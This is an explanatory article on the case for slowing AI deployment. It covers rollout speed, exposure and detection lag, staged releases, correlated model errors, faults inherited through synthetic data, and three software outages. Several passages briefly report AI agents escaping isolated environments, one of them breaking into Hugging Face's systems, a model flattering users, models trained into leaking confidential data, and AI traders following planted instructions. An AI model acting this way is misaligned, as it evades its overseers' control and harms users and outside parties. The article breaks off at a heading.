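# Slowing or speeding up the deployment of AI systems: how fast rollout spreads faults, and whether developers can agree to hold back

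## What is the argument for slowing AI deployment?

Deploying an AI system means putting it into use, whether by the public, paying customers or the developer's own staff. OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022, and since then a small group of companies has competed to release more capable models to more people. Companies that build the most capable models of their time are called frontier developers. In 2026 they include OpenAI, Anthropic (the maker of the Claude models), Google DeepMind and Meta.

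Advocates of slowing deployment argue that every release contains faults nobody found beforehand. A fault here is any defect in a released system, from an ordinary coding bug to an unwanted behaviour the model picked up in training. A quick release exposes many people to these faults before anyone can correct them. A company that slowed down alone would lose too much ground to its competitors, so they conclude that the companies should slow down together.

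People seldom argue for slowing deployment specifically. Most of the public discussion in 2026 was about "pacing", which means deliberately limiting the speed of AI progress or release without stopping it. When the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI called for a slowdown in September, they meant slower development, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). An older essay, AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*, is broader and covers both measures to slow AI in general and measures that require proof of safety before a particular step. Two people who agree that AI should "slow down" may therefore want quite different things.

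### Three speeds

Development speed is how quickly developers build more capable models. Release cadence is how often they put out a new version. Rollout speed is how quickly one release reaches all its intended users.

A hypothetical company finishes a new model every quarter, releases it immediately, and switches all of its 100 million users to it that day. If the company instead moves users over thirty days, only the rollout speed changes. If it releases only every second model but keeps the one-day switch, the release cadence halves while research continues at the same pace. If its researchers make each quarterly model twice as big an improvement, development speeds up, but the release dates and the one-day switch stay the same.

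A forum post from 2026, *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?*, says a new frontier model comes out roughly every four to six weeks. That figure doesn't measure how much better each model was than the last, or how many people had access to it on the first day.

The three speeds also affect faults differently. Rollout speed determines how many people encounter a fault in the first days. Release cadence determines how often a new batch of faults arrives and how long testers have with each version. Development speed influences how unfamiliar the next model is and how much damage it could do if it misbehaved.

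### From training to use

A developer trains a model by adjusting its weights (the many numbers that determine how it responds) until it performs well on text and on tasks. Testing takes place during and after training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's development and release into research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to a Japanese news summary of the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the model and its safeguards must both pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage.

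Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own model for real work, often before any public release. At OpenAI, a model at this stage can reach the internet, the staff's Slack messages, and the company's source code and internal infrastructure, so it can do damage before the public has heard of it. OpenAI describes the move to internal deployment as a major change in risk, 日本時事新聞 reports.

The developer may next make a limited release, to vetted customers or to a small group of ordinary users. OpenAI reserves some of its strongest cyber-defence and life-science capabilities for professionals it has screened. In a staged rollout, the developer gives a release to a small share of users first and widens it only if nothing goes wrong. The next stage is general availability, when anyone who signs up can use the model and other firms can build products on it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance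 of frontier AI, part II* uses "deployers" for all organisations that serve models or AI-based applications to end users, so the developer may be just one of many deployers.

Two further steps, silent updates and open-weight releases, get less attention. In a silent update, a developer changes a live model but keeps its name, so users of the same product get different behaviour from one day to the next. A developer can also publish a model's weights, which lets anyone download and run it, and nobody can recall the copies.

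A rollback withdraws a release and restores the previous version. How much it achieves depends on how far the model's rollout has progressed.

| Step | Who uses the model | What the developer can undo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training and testing | Researchers, in an isolated environment | Nearly everything, so long as the isolation holds |
| Internal deployment | Staff, on real work | Access, but not what the model has already sent outside the company |
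| Limited release | Screened customers or a small share of users | Access, with few people to move back |
| General availability | Anyone who signs up, and other firms' customers | Access, at the price of breaking products that others have built on the model |
| Silent update | Everyone already using the product | The update, if the developer has kept the old version |
| Release of weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | Nothing |

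Even when a developer can withdraw a model, someone has to notice the fault first. The time between a fault's release and its discovery is called the detection lag. It can be short when the developer is watching closely, and stopping the system can then take longer than spotting the problem. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks step by step on its own) used a gap in its isolated training environment to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the company stopped the job only after two and a half hours, according to 日本時事新聞's summary of the company's account. OpenAI has since built a control that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. There is less reason to expect a lag of minutes outside the laboratory, where a model has millions of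 users and no one reads most of the conversations.

### The five premises

Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Releases carry faults that testing misses.
2. A faster release exposes more people before anyone detects the fault.
3. Nobody can undo some of the resulting harm.
4. Competition punishes a developer that slows down alone.
5. Developers can feasibly agree to slow down together.

Therefore they should adopt a coordinated slowdown, an arrangement under which several developers hold back together so that none loses ground by doing so.

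The claim about testing is the least disputed of the five, and developers make it themselves. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited use by the company's own staff revealed kinds of misbehaviour that its tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, improved the tests and safeguards, and then restored access. It explains that test conditions never perfectly match real use, which is a reason to expect even careful developers to miss faults.

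Premise 2 is about exposure, the amount of use a faulty release gets before the developer withdraws or repairs it. Exposure is measured in user-days, so a million people using a faulty model for three days makes three million user-days. A faster rollout doesn't always increase exposure, because more users also means more chances for someone to notice the fault. If ten times as many users find the fault ten times sooner, exposure is the same. The premise therefore holds only if the detection lag shrinks by a smaller factor than the audience grows, a factual question whose answer could differ between faults. A model that insults people gets reported within hours, but one that is subtly wrong about drug doses may not be, however many people are asking.

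A second reason to widen access slowly is that it buys time to reduce harms, through safety research or new rules and institutions, even if it doesn't reveal faults any sooner. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), a paper built around a formal model of technological risk, separates this benefit from the value of learning about harms. In the version of the model that includes such remedies, harms are no easier to mitigate at large scale than at small scale, and may be harder.

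Irreversibility (premise 3) determines how much a developer risks by releasing fast. A rollback does not retrieve a leaked file or a stolen password, and it does not help someone who has already acted on bad medical advice. If a rollback repaired everything, a fast release with a bad fault would cause only some embarrassment and a few days' work, and the developer could reasonably take the risk. The share of harm that cannot be undone will vary a lot from fault to fault.

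Premise 4 rests on the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by pressing on, whatever the others do, although all of them would prefer that everyone held back. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the AI companies in July. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) adds that investors put pressure on companies to keep going. By an outside estimate, Anthropic alone entered agreements for computing power worth up to 517 billion dollars in the eleven months to August 2026, and a company that commits that much money is counting on moving quickly.

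All of this evidence is about developing models rather than deploying them. A company that stopped improving its models for a year could well fall behind its competitors, but it would probably lose much less by spreading each release over two weeks instead of one day. If slower rollout does a developer little harm, the developer can do it without an agreement. The case for coordination applies only to kinds of slowness that would seriously disadvantage a company, and the usual argument doesn't establish that slower rollout is one of them.

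Premise 5 raises two separate problems, reaching an agreement and keeping it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) uses a formal model to show how, without government involvement, the threat that everyone will race later can give profit-seeking firms a reason to hold back now. The forum post on slowdowns suggests starting with a coordinated delay of one or two weeks per quarter. It argues that Chinese developers, whom it assumes to be three to six months behind, would give up little by joining. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* finds the idealised case for restraint quite strong. It considers the hard questions to be which forms of restraint are feasible in practice, and which would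 be desirable given the benefits they delay.

### Who disagrees

Some people favor releasing AI systems early to learn from their use. They argue that no fixed set of tests can reveal everything a model will do, so developers find the remaining faults through limited, closely monitored use. OpenAI calls this approach iterative deployment.

Others want to speed up deployment because they count delay itself as a harm. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the White House's terms for the industry as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The occasion was an accord that The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) describes as voluntary. Enthusiasts are not the only ones who see harm in delay. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and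 if he is right, each year of waiting would leave people sick who could have been cured.

A third group accepts the need to slow down but wants the law to set the pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry regulate itself and points out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when he proposed to slow it. The gap between this group and the companies has narrowed somewhat. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined principles for legislation in November. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds Anthropic's standards badly inadequate but agrees with Amodei that federal rules should be a minimum that individual states can exceed.

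### What the current proposals would slow

Premises 1 to 3 are about deployment because they describe what happens when a faulty system reaches users. The premises about competition and agreement could apply to any of the three speeds, but most proposals under discussion in late 2026 apply them to development.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 staff at frontier companies, calls for tools to pace "automated AI development". Amodei wants to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". One of his two reasons is recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable successors, which then do the same. The other is an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal security test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Neither danger begins with a public release. The model mainly responsible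 for the July break-in was an internal research model that OpenAI had no plans to release, as 日本時事新聞 notes, so a slower public rollout would not have prevented it.

OpenAI's proposals also target development. The company wants developers to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, with safeguards in place before each step up, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues for structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) continues. Anthropic has delayed the first phase of training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones,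 which restricts one kind of internal deployment in order to slow development.

Some measures do apply to release. Siegler's *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (August 2026) points to a White House plan to vet frontier models before their wide release, and to a proposal by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind for a standards body that would test them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) covers both deployment and development. A model that reaches its "High" threshold of dangerous capability must have adequate safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" must also have them during development, whether or not OpenAI means to deploy it. Embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with employee-like access inside a developer, could check whether developers keep their promises about deployment and development.

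But none of these proposals limits how fast a release spreads once it is out, which is the speed that premise 2 is about. A test before release may delay the release and so make releases less frequent. Once the model has passed, the developer can still give it to every user that same afternoon, along with any faults the test missed. The forum post's one or two weeks per quarter would shift release dates in the same way.

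## How does a faster rollout spread a fault further?

The harm a faulty release does depends on how much people use it. Suppose N people use the release each day, the developer takes D days to discover the fault and another R days to roll the release back, and the fault does harm h times per user-day. Then:

harm = h × N × (D + R)

The exposure is N × (D + R). If the number of users changes during that time, exposure is the sum of the number of people using the faulty version each day, until no one is using it.

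A hypothetical chatbot has 100 million users, and its new version gives dangerous advice about mixing medicines once per 10,000 user-days. The developer needs two days to notice the fault and half a day to withdraw the version. If everyone gets the new version at once, exposure reaches 250 million user-days and it gives dangerous advice about 25,000 times. If the developer limits the release to 1% of users, exposure is 2.5 million user-days and it gives dangerous advice about 250 times.

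This hundredfold saving assumes that the developer notices the fault within two days in both cases, which may not be true.

### How the developer finds out

Part of the detection lag has nothing to do with the number of users. Bad advice may take a day to make anyone ill, and an engineer needs time to work out what went wrong. The rest is time spent waiting for complaints. Call the fixed part L days, and suppose the developer acts after k complaints and a share r of harms leads to one. Complaints then arrive at a rate of r × h × N a day, so it takes k / (r × h × N) days to collect k of them. Putting this into the formula gives:

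harm = h × N × (L + R) + k / r

The last term doesn't contain N. If the developer waits for 200 complaints and one harm in a hundred leads to a complaint, the fault will do harm 20,000 times before anyone acts, however slowly the release spreads. If the chatbot's two-day lag is all spent waiting for complaints, holding the release to 1% of users only reduces the total from 25,000 to 20,050, and the complaints take 200 days to come in. No developer would wait that long, so the fault would go out to everyone.

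A slow rollout therefore helps most when the developer measures the new version separately. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a guide for engineers who run online services, gives the example of an update that fails 20% of requests. If the update handles 5% of the traffic, the error rate for the whole service is 1%, which is easy to mistake for ordinary noise. Engineers who count errors for each version see 20% in the new one and almost none in the old, so releasing the update to a small first group, called a canary, is enough to expose the problem.

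*Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019) describes how this comparison was automated at Uber. In its example schedule, a new feature goes to 1%, 5%, 20%, 50% and 100% of users on five successive days. Until the last stage, an equally large group keeps the old version for comparison. A sequential test, which allows constant checking without increasing false alarms, stops the rollout if an important measure gets worse.

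One-day stages can still be too short. If the chatbot followed Uber's schedule and its developer needed two and a half days to find and withdraw the fault, the release would have reached 20% of users by then. That would mean 16 million user-days of exposure and about 1,600 cases of dangerous advice, which is far fewer than 25,000 but more than six times as many as for a release held at 1%.

### Which faults a staged rollout misses

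Now suppose the fault does harm only once per 10 million user-days. A three-day stage with 1 million users provides 3 million user-days, so the developer should expect 0.3 harms. The chance of seeing at least one is 1 − e^(−0.3), or about 26%. The chance of seeing two or more, which might make someone suspect a pattern, is under 4%. After full release, the same fault does harm about ten times a day.

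| How often the fault does harm | Chance that the three-day stage shows it at least once | Harms per day after full release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Once per 10,000 user-days | Practically certain | 10,000 |
| Once per 1 million user-days | 95% | 100 |
| Once per 10 million user-days | 26% | 10 |
| Once per 100 million user-days | 3% | 1 |

Drug-safety researchers have the same problem with rare side effects. Statisticians use the "rule of three", which says that if a side effect occurs in none of n patients, its true rate could still be as high as about 3 in n, with 95% confidence. By this rule, even if a stage of 3 million user-days passes without a single harm, there could still be as many as 100 harms a day after full release. How much that matters depends on whether the harm is as minor as an odd joke or as serious as a death.

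A larger first group doesn't help catch faults that take time to appear. If a chatbot makes people emotionally dependent on it after a month of use, nobody will see this in three days. The first group may also differ from everyone else. Zhao and colleagues warn that a feature tested in a couple of cities can still go wrong when it reaches other cities.

Staging thus catches frequent faults that quickly affect something the developer measures, and tends to miss the rest. There are few figures from practice, but the navigation company Waze estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services, including most of those that users notice, according to Google Cloud's *Canary analysis*.

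Developers may be able to find some rare faults without exposing more users. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each of a set of test questions was to get a harmful answer, even when the model usually refused. If the probabilities for n questions are p1, p2 and so on, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2)…(1 − pn), so very small probabilities add up over billions of questions.

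The researchers found that the highest probabilities grow in a regular way as the number of questions increases. They rescaled these probabilities as −log(−log p), fitted a straight line against the logarithm of the number of questions, and extended the line. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The method assumes that the test questions resemble those real users will ask. It also requires the developer to know what behaviour to look for, so it wouldn't help with a fault nobody had thought of.

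### What the waiting users lose

While 1 million people try the new version for three days, the other 99 million keep the old one and miss 297 million user-days of the new version's improvements.

Suppose one release in ten has the common fault from the first example. Holding each release to 1% then avoids an average of 2,475 harms per release. If the new version would also have prevented one equally serious harm per 120,000 user-days, waiting allows as many harms as it avoids. If the new version would have prevented harms more often than that, waiting allows more harms than it avoids.

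The balance shifts most toward a fast rollout when the release is a repair. If the old version gives dangerous advice once per 10,000 user-days and the new one corrects this, a three-day wait leads to 29,700 harms, more than releasing the faulty version to everyone caused in the first example. A rule that slowed every release equally would be a bad one because it would also delay repairs.

### When new versions arrive before the fault is found

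The discussion so far has covered only a single release. A developer that releases a version every 14 days and takes 30 days to find a fault will have released two more versions by then, on days 14 and 28. Engineers then have to search three sets of changes for the cause. Going back to the version before the fault also means losing the improvements and security fixes in the two later versions.

Frequent releases also leave less time for testing on users. Google advises running one canary at a time because overlapping ones confuse the measurements, so if a new version comes out every 14 days, each canary can last at most 14 days. A 14-day canary with 1 million users has a 75% chance of revealing the fault that does harm once per 10 million user-days.

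Google recommends frequent releases for a good reason. Each one contains fewer changes, which makes it easier to roll back. Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, who worked on the problem at Netflix, point out in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) that more frequent deployment also risks more defective releases. Both can be right. If each release brings f new faults, about f × 30 / 14 undiscovered faults are in use at any time. Releasing half as often halves that number only if each release still brings f faults, despite containing more changes.

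Engineers can often divide an update to ordinary software into small changes, but retraining a model can alter its answers to questions that nobody meant to affect. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) asked three successive OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each of 900 test questions 50 times. They counted a question as broken by an upgrade only if the success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and chance couldn't explain the drop. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, average scores rose on all three tests, including by 7.3 points in olympiad mathematics, but the upgrade broke 5% of the knowledge questions, 6% of the mathematics questions and 8.3% of the instruction-following tasks.

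The shares in everyday use are probably lower, because Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models still had room to improve or get worse. But a developer that watches only the average would miss these faults. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) compared possible warning signs of them, including the model's own confidence, across six benchmarks and found none that worked for every kind of task.

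### Faults that set off no alarm

When an update crashes a computer, as CrowdStrike's did to millions of Windows machines in July 2024, the failure is obvious. A chatbot that flatters its users, as a version of GPT-4o did in 2025, or gives them bad advice still replies promptly and in good English, and the server records a success.

Health checks miss some faults even in the infrastructure that AI runs on. *Even the fastest AI clusters can be held back* (Vashishtha, 2026) describes releasing low-level software to large groups of AI chips over two weeks, region by region. The checks catch machines that fail to restart, but many important faults appear only after hours of heavy work, so a pilot group can pass without revealing them. Checks can also stop a rollout over faults that the update did not cause. One of Vashishtha's rollouts stopped because too many machines had restarted badly, but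 those machines had been stuck for hours before the update reached them.

Such comparisons are harder for model releases. According to *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026), engineers developed canary methods for software they could judge by system performance or user engagement, and few researchers have studied how well these methods work for models when the incoming data keeps changing. During a staged rollout of a chatbot, a person or another model has to judge whether its answers have become worse.

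Businesses that build on a model may not know that it has changed. Providers publish release notes but rarely say which behaviours an update has broken, according to *Test Before You Deploy* (2026). *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) adds that such faults go unnoticed until users complain. The detection lag is then mostly time spent waiting for complaints, and a slower rollout helps least in that situation.

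### Many products resting on one model

The number of users in the exposure formula is easy to underestimate because a fault in a model reaches the developer's own customers and also those of every business that has built a product on it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI agents, puts the combined market share of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at 80%, and warns that a flaw at any of them could quickly reach every application built on its models. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) reports that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has identified this concentration as a possible risk to the whole financial system.

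Businesses can slow the spread of a fault by pinning their products to a particular version of the model and switching when they are ready. Because they switch at different times, the new version rolls out in stages without anyone planning it. They can do this only until the provider retires the old version. *When the Model Retires* (2026) examined open-source applications that moved away from retired models and found that four in five did so only after the model had stopped working. By then their developers had no time to test the replacement gradually.

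Researchers call heavy reliance on the same model, or on very similar ones, algorithmic monoculture. Kleinberg and Raghavan formalised the idea in 2021. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises their finding that a shared scoring method can look best to each organisation that uses it and still leave society worse off than separate, less precise methods would. Organisations that share a method all make the same mistakes at the same time.

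If different companies' models also fail alike, switching provider offers less protection. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using two public sets of multiple-choice results covering 349 and 71 models. In the smaller set, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. In the larger set, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even when they came from different companies.

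The researchers then simulated a job market with 20 firms, each of which interviews the top quarter of applicants. If the firms chose independently, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm ranked applicants with a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none, though some of them may have been unsuitable. However, when the researchers limited the number of jobs and let applicants choose between offers, those who found work got jobs they liked better if all the firms used the same model.

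The correlation between models' mistakes may also be weaker than it looks. Raghavan later re-examined the same two sources of data with Jo and Garg in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026). They object that two models can make the same mistakes just because some questions are hard. Once they allowed for difficulty, most of the correlation disappeared, and some of it became slightly negative. But in a second test, which looked only at OpenAI's models, this correction hid similarity that was probably real. It counted every question that all the models got wrong as "hard", so the models seemed independent. The correlation came back when they added more varied models. They conclude that they cannot tell whether models share mistakes because the questions are hard or because the models are similar.

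The same doubt applies to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. An event that surprises everyone makes all forecasters wrong in the same direction. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) offers more concrete evidence. When three models wrote programs from identical instructions, only three of the vulnerabilities were unique to one model.

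Why different models give the same wrong answer makes little difference to the person who receives it, but it affects how much a slower rollout would help. Slowing the rollout doesn't help with a fault that every model shares, because the fault didn't arrive with any particular release, and a canary test that compares the new version with the old one won't show it if both have it. The case for slowing is much stronger when one new model brings a new fault to thousands of products.

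Correlated errors can also lengthen the detection lag, because developers use models to check other models. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrates less accurate models, partly because it marks wrong answers as correct when it would have made the same mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that the same problem arises when one kind of model both writes and tests software.

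Some faults appear only when many systems act together. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, examined this with AI traders. If the part of each trader's behaviour that doesn't correct the price has variance σ², and the average correlation between traders is ρ, then the variance of the average over m traders is:

(1 − ρ)σ² / m + ρσ²

Adding traders shrinks the first term but not the second. In an experiment with seven models and 64 trading scenarios, one model alone had a variance of 0.021, and the floor was 0.010. Even an unlimited number of such traders would therefore remove only about half of the variance. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), by two Federal Reserve economists, derives a similar floor for any group of AI agents that share a model.

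Ross and colleagues also ran a simulated market. AI traders with accurate information brought the price closer to the asset's true value. But when all of them received the same false commentary, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times the baseline once they had taken over the market. The commentary told them to trade on a false estimate, so the experiment partly measured how readily they follow planted instructions. Still, the error grew with their share of the market, so a trial that gave AI 1% of the trading would probably have missed the problem.

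### Faults passed on to later models

Rolling back a model removes it from use, but its faults may already be in the next one, because developers often train new models partly on text written by older ones (synthetic data).

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a mostly harmless example. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI noticed this in November 2025 but found the cause only after GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026. During training, it had unknowingly given high rewards for metaphors about creatures in an optional "Nerdy" personality. That personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin". The habit then spread to answers outside the personality, and some of the models' output went back into the training data.

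GPT-5.5 was already in training by the time OpenAI understood this. It never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding tool to suppress the mentions. Withdrawing GPT-5.4 would not have removed the fault from GPT-5.5. Exposure to an inherited fault therefore has to include the user-days of every later model that has it. When the gap between models is shorter, the next one is more likely to start training before anyone has traced the fault.

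Other faults may be harder to filter out of training data than the word "goblin". In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, Dixit (2026) trained the open model Llama 3.3 70B on about 1,000 synthetic records of an AI agent at work, some of which included harmful actions such as shutting down another agent's process. In a test scenario designed to induce leaks of confidential information, the rate of leaking rose from 4.6% to 24.9%. When the harmful actions were removed from the records before training, the rate still rose to 24.6%. Records that contained only harmless actions from the start raised it to 15.5%. The result comes from one model and a single test prompt, and the retrained models showed no increase in other tests for scheming.

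In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) told one model to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase unrelated text. A second model trained on the paraphrases became up to 19 percentage points more likely to prefer that animal, even when the text expressed dislike for it. Researchers call this subliminal learning, and nobody could have detected the preference by reading the training data.

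Subliminal learning may be less dangerous than it sounds. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect depends on LoRA, a training method that uses less compute because it adjusts a small add-on instead of the whole model. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and usually faded when the model's opening instructions changed between training and testing. Dixit also used LoRA, so Dixit's leaking result may not carry over to full training either.

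Other experiments point in both directions:

- *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) studied training in which a teacher model guides a student's own answers. Filtering out the bad answers left the Llama student misaligned in 39.6% of cases, compared with 39.3% without filtering.
- *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) trained models repeatedly on synthetic text. A measure of gender bias generally rose before the score on a general-knowledge test fell noticeably. With human-written text, the bias stayed roughly level.
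- *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) made safe models misaligned by retraining them on their own safe answers. Random harmless questions didn't have this effect. The researchers had to select the questions with the help of a model that was already misaligned.
- *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) had models predict which training data would cause trouble and removed it. In one audit of GPT-4.1, this limited the increase in misalignment to 0.09, compared with 0.13 without filtering.

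The evidence shows that inheritance is a realistic risk, but not how often serious faults pass between frontier models. The goblin example shows only that a habit can survive several releases at a company that is looking for it.

### Weights that nobody can recall

The developer of a faulty open-weight model can only publish a corrected version and ask people to install it. Exposure continues until every user stops using the faulty copy, which may never happen.

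Suppose 1 million people are running a faulty open-weight model every day when its developer announces the fault, and half of the remaining users replace it every 180 days. After the announcement, they will accumulate about 260 million user-days on the faulty model, slightly more than the 250 million in the first example, where 100 million people used a hosted chatbot for two and a half days. A faulty open-weight model can therefore do as much harm as a hosted one with a hundred times as many users.

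The 180 days are an assumption, but there is some reason to expect people to replace a downloaded model slowly. Most of the applications in *When the Model Retires* changed models only when the old one stopped working, and a downloaded model keeps working. The developer also can't see how people use it on their own computers, so the fault may take longer to discover.

A downloaded model doesn't change on its own, so a bad new version of an open-weight model reaches only those who choose to install it. But the developer can't take a model back after publishing its weights, so any staged rollout has to come first. The developer can host the model for a while, gradually give more people access, and release the weights once it is satisfied.

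## What does the record of ordinary software show?

Ordinary software has a much longer record of releases and failures than AI models. After a large outage, companies often publish a post-mortem, a detailed account of what went wrong. Three post-mortems from 2024 and 2025 show what can happen when a company sends a fault to all its customers at once. They don't show whether companies that release more often have more failures, because that requires comparing many releases or many teams.

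### Three faults that went everywhere at once

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a security program that watches companies' computers for signs of an attack. The company updates the program itself fairly rarely, but it sends out small files that tell the program what to look for. It does this 10 to 12 times a day, according to CRN's *CrowdStrike Exec*.

At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent one of these files to Windows computers. The file required Falcon to check 21 pieces of information, but the program supplied only 20. When Falcon tried to read the twenty-first, it read past the end of its list and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) records that the company withdrew the file at 05:27. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the fault affected about 8.5 million computers. That was less than 1%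 of all Windows machines, but CrowdStrike's customers included more than half of the 500 largest American companies.

Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it, but at first CrowdStrike and its customers had to repair by hand the computers that had already crashed.

The mismatch had been in the program since February. CrowdStrike had released that version in stages, to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The staged release didn't reveal the fault because, in the tests and in the first four files that used the new feature, the twenty-first field contained a wildcard, which matches anything, so Falcon never looked for the missing value. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) adds that the tool for checking files before release was also written as if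 the program would supply 21 values.

CrowdStrike had thus released the program in stages, but not the file that set off the fault. Meyers (2024), a CrowdStrike executive, told Congress in *Testimony of Adam Meyers* that the company now releases these files to successively larger groups of computers. Customers also have more control over when they receive them.

Google Cloud, which rents computing services to other businesses, had a similar failure on 12 June 2025. Its Service Control program checks whether each request is authorised and within the customer's quota. On 29 May, Google began adding a feature to this program, one region at a time. The new code could not handle a policy with blank fields, but no such policy arrived during the rollout.

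Two weeks later, one did, and Google's system copied it to every region within seconds, crashing Service Control around the world. According to Google's incident report, reproduced in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), engineers were investigating within two minutes and had found the cause within ten. But in some of the larger regions, the restarting copies of Service Control all contacted the same database at once and overloaded it. The outage also took down the page where Google reports outages, so customers waited about an hour for the first notice.

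Google promised to roll out its policy data in stages, as well as its code. It also argued that a feature flag, a switch that lets engineers turn on new code for a few customers at a time, would have caught the fault before it reached the public. Hochstein (2025), in *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up*, asks how Google can know this, since the code had run without trouble for two weeks. This is a good objection, because if Google had turned the feature on in every region by 12 June, a flag would not have limited the fault's spread. Staging the data is the more convincing remedy, because Service Control would have crashed in the first region while the others kept running. Hochstein wonders whether staging will cause new failures when regions temporarily hold different data.

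Cloudflare handles traffic for many websites and filters out attacks. Part of its software uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether a visitor is a person or a bot. The model needs a list of the traits to use, which Cloudflare regenerated every five minutes and sent to its whole network.

On 18 November 2025, engineers at Cloudflare changed the permissions on a database, and the query that produced a list of traits for the company's software began to return duplicates. The software normally used about 60 traits and accepted at most 200. The faulty list exceeded that limit, and the software crashed instead of ignoring the list. People who tried to visit the websites of Cloudflare's customers saw error pages.

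The engineers were changing the database gradually, which made the problem harder to understand. Every five minutes the system produced either a good list or a bad one, depending on which part of the database answered the query, so the network kept failing and recovering. This pattern led the engineers to suspect an attack (Cloudflare, 2025). An automated test had detected the problem within three minutes of the first errors, but almost three hours passed before the engineers stopped distributing the bad lists.

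| | CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Google Cloud, June 2025 | Cloudflare, November 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the company sent out | A threat-detection file | Quota policy data | A list of traits for detecting bots |
| How fast it spread | To every Windows computer that connected within 78 minutes | Worldwide within seconds | Across the network, with a new list every five minutes |
| Time until the company withdrew or disabled it | 78 minutes | 40 minutes | About 3 hours |
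| Time until nearly everything worked again | 10 days | Up to 2 hours 40 minutes in the slowest region | About 5½ hours |

All three companies released their programs in stages but sent out configuration files or data immediately. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) calls this difference a serious gap. Cloudflare released new program versions first to employees and then to growing shares of customers, and could automatically reverse a bad one. A configuration change, however, reached the whole network within seconds.

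CrowdStrike and Cloudflare used the faster route so they could respond quickly when attackers changed tactics, and Google used it to keep a customer's quota the same everywhere. Cloudflare now admits that near-instant changes are useful but "rarely necessary". By May 2026, it had built a system called Snapstone, which releases configuration changes gradually and withdraws them if something goes wrong. Cloudflare expects that the faulty list would now affect only a small percentage of traffic.

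### How much a staged release would have saved

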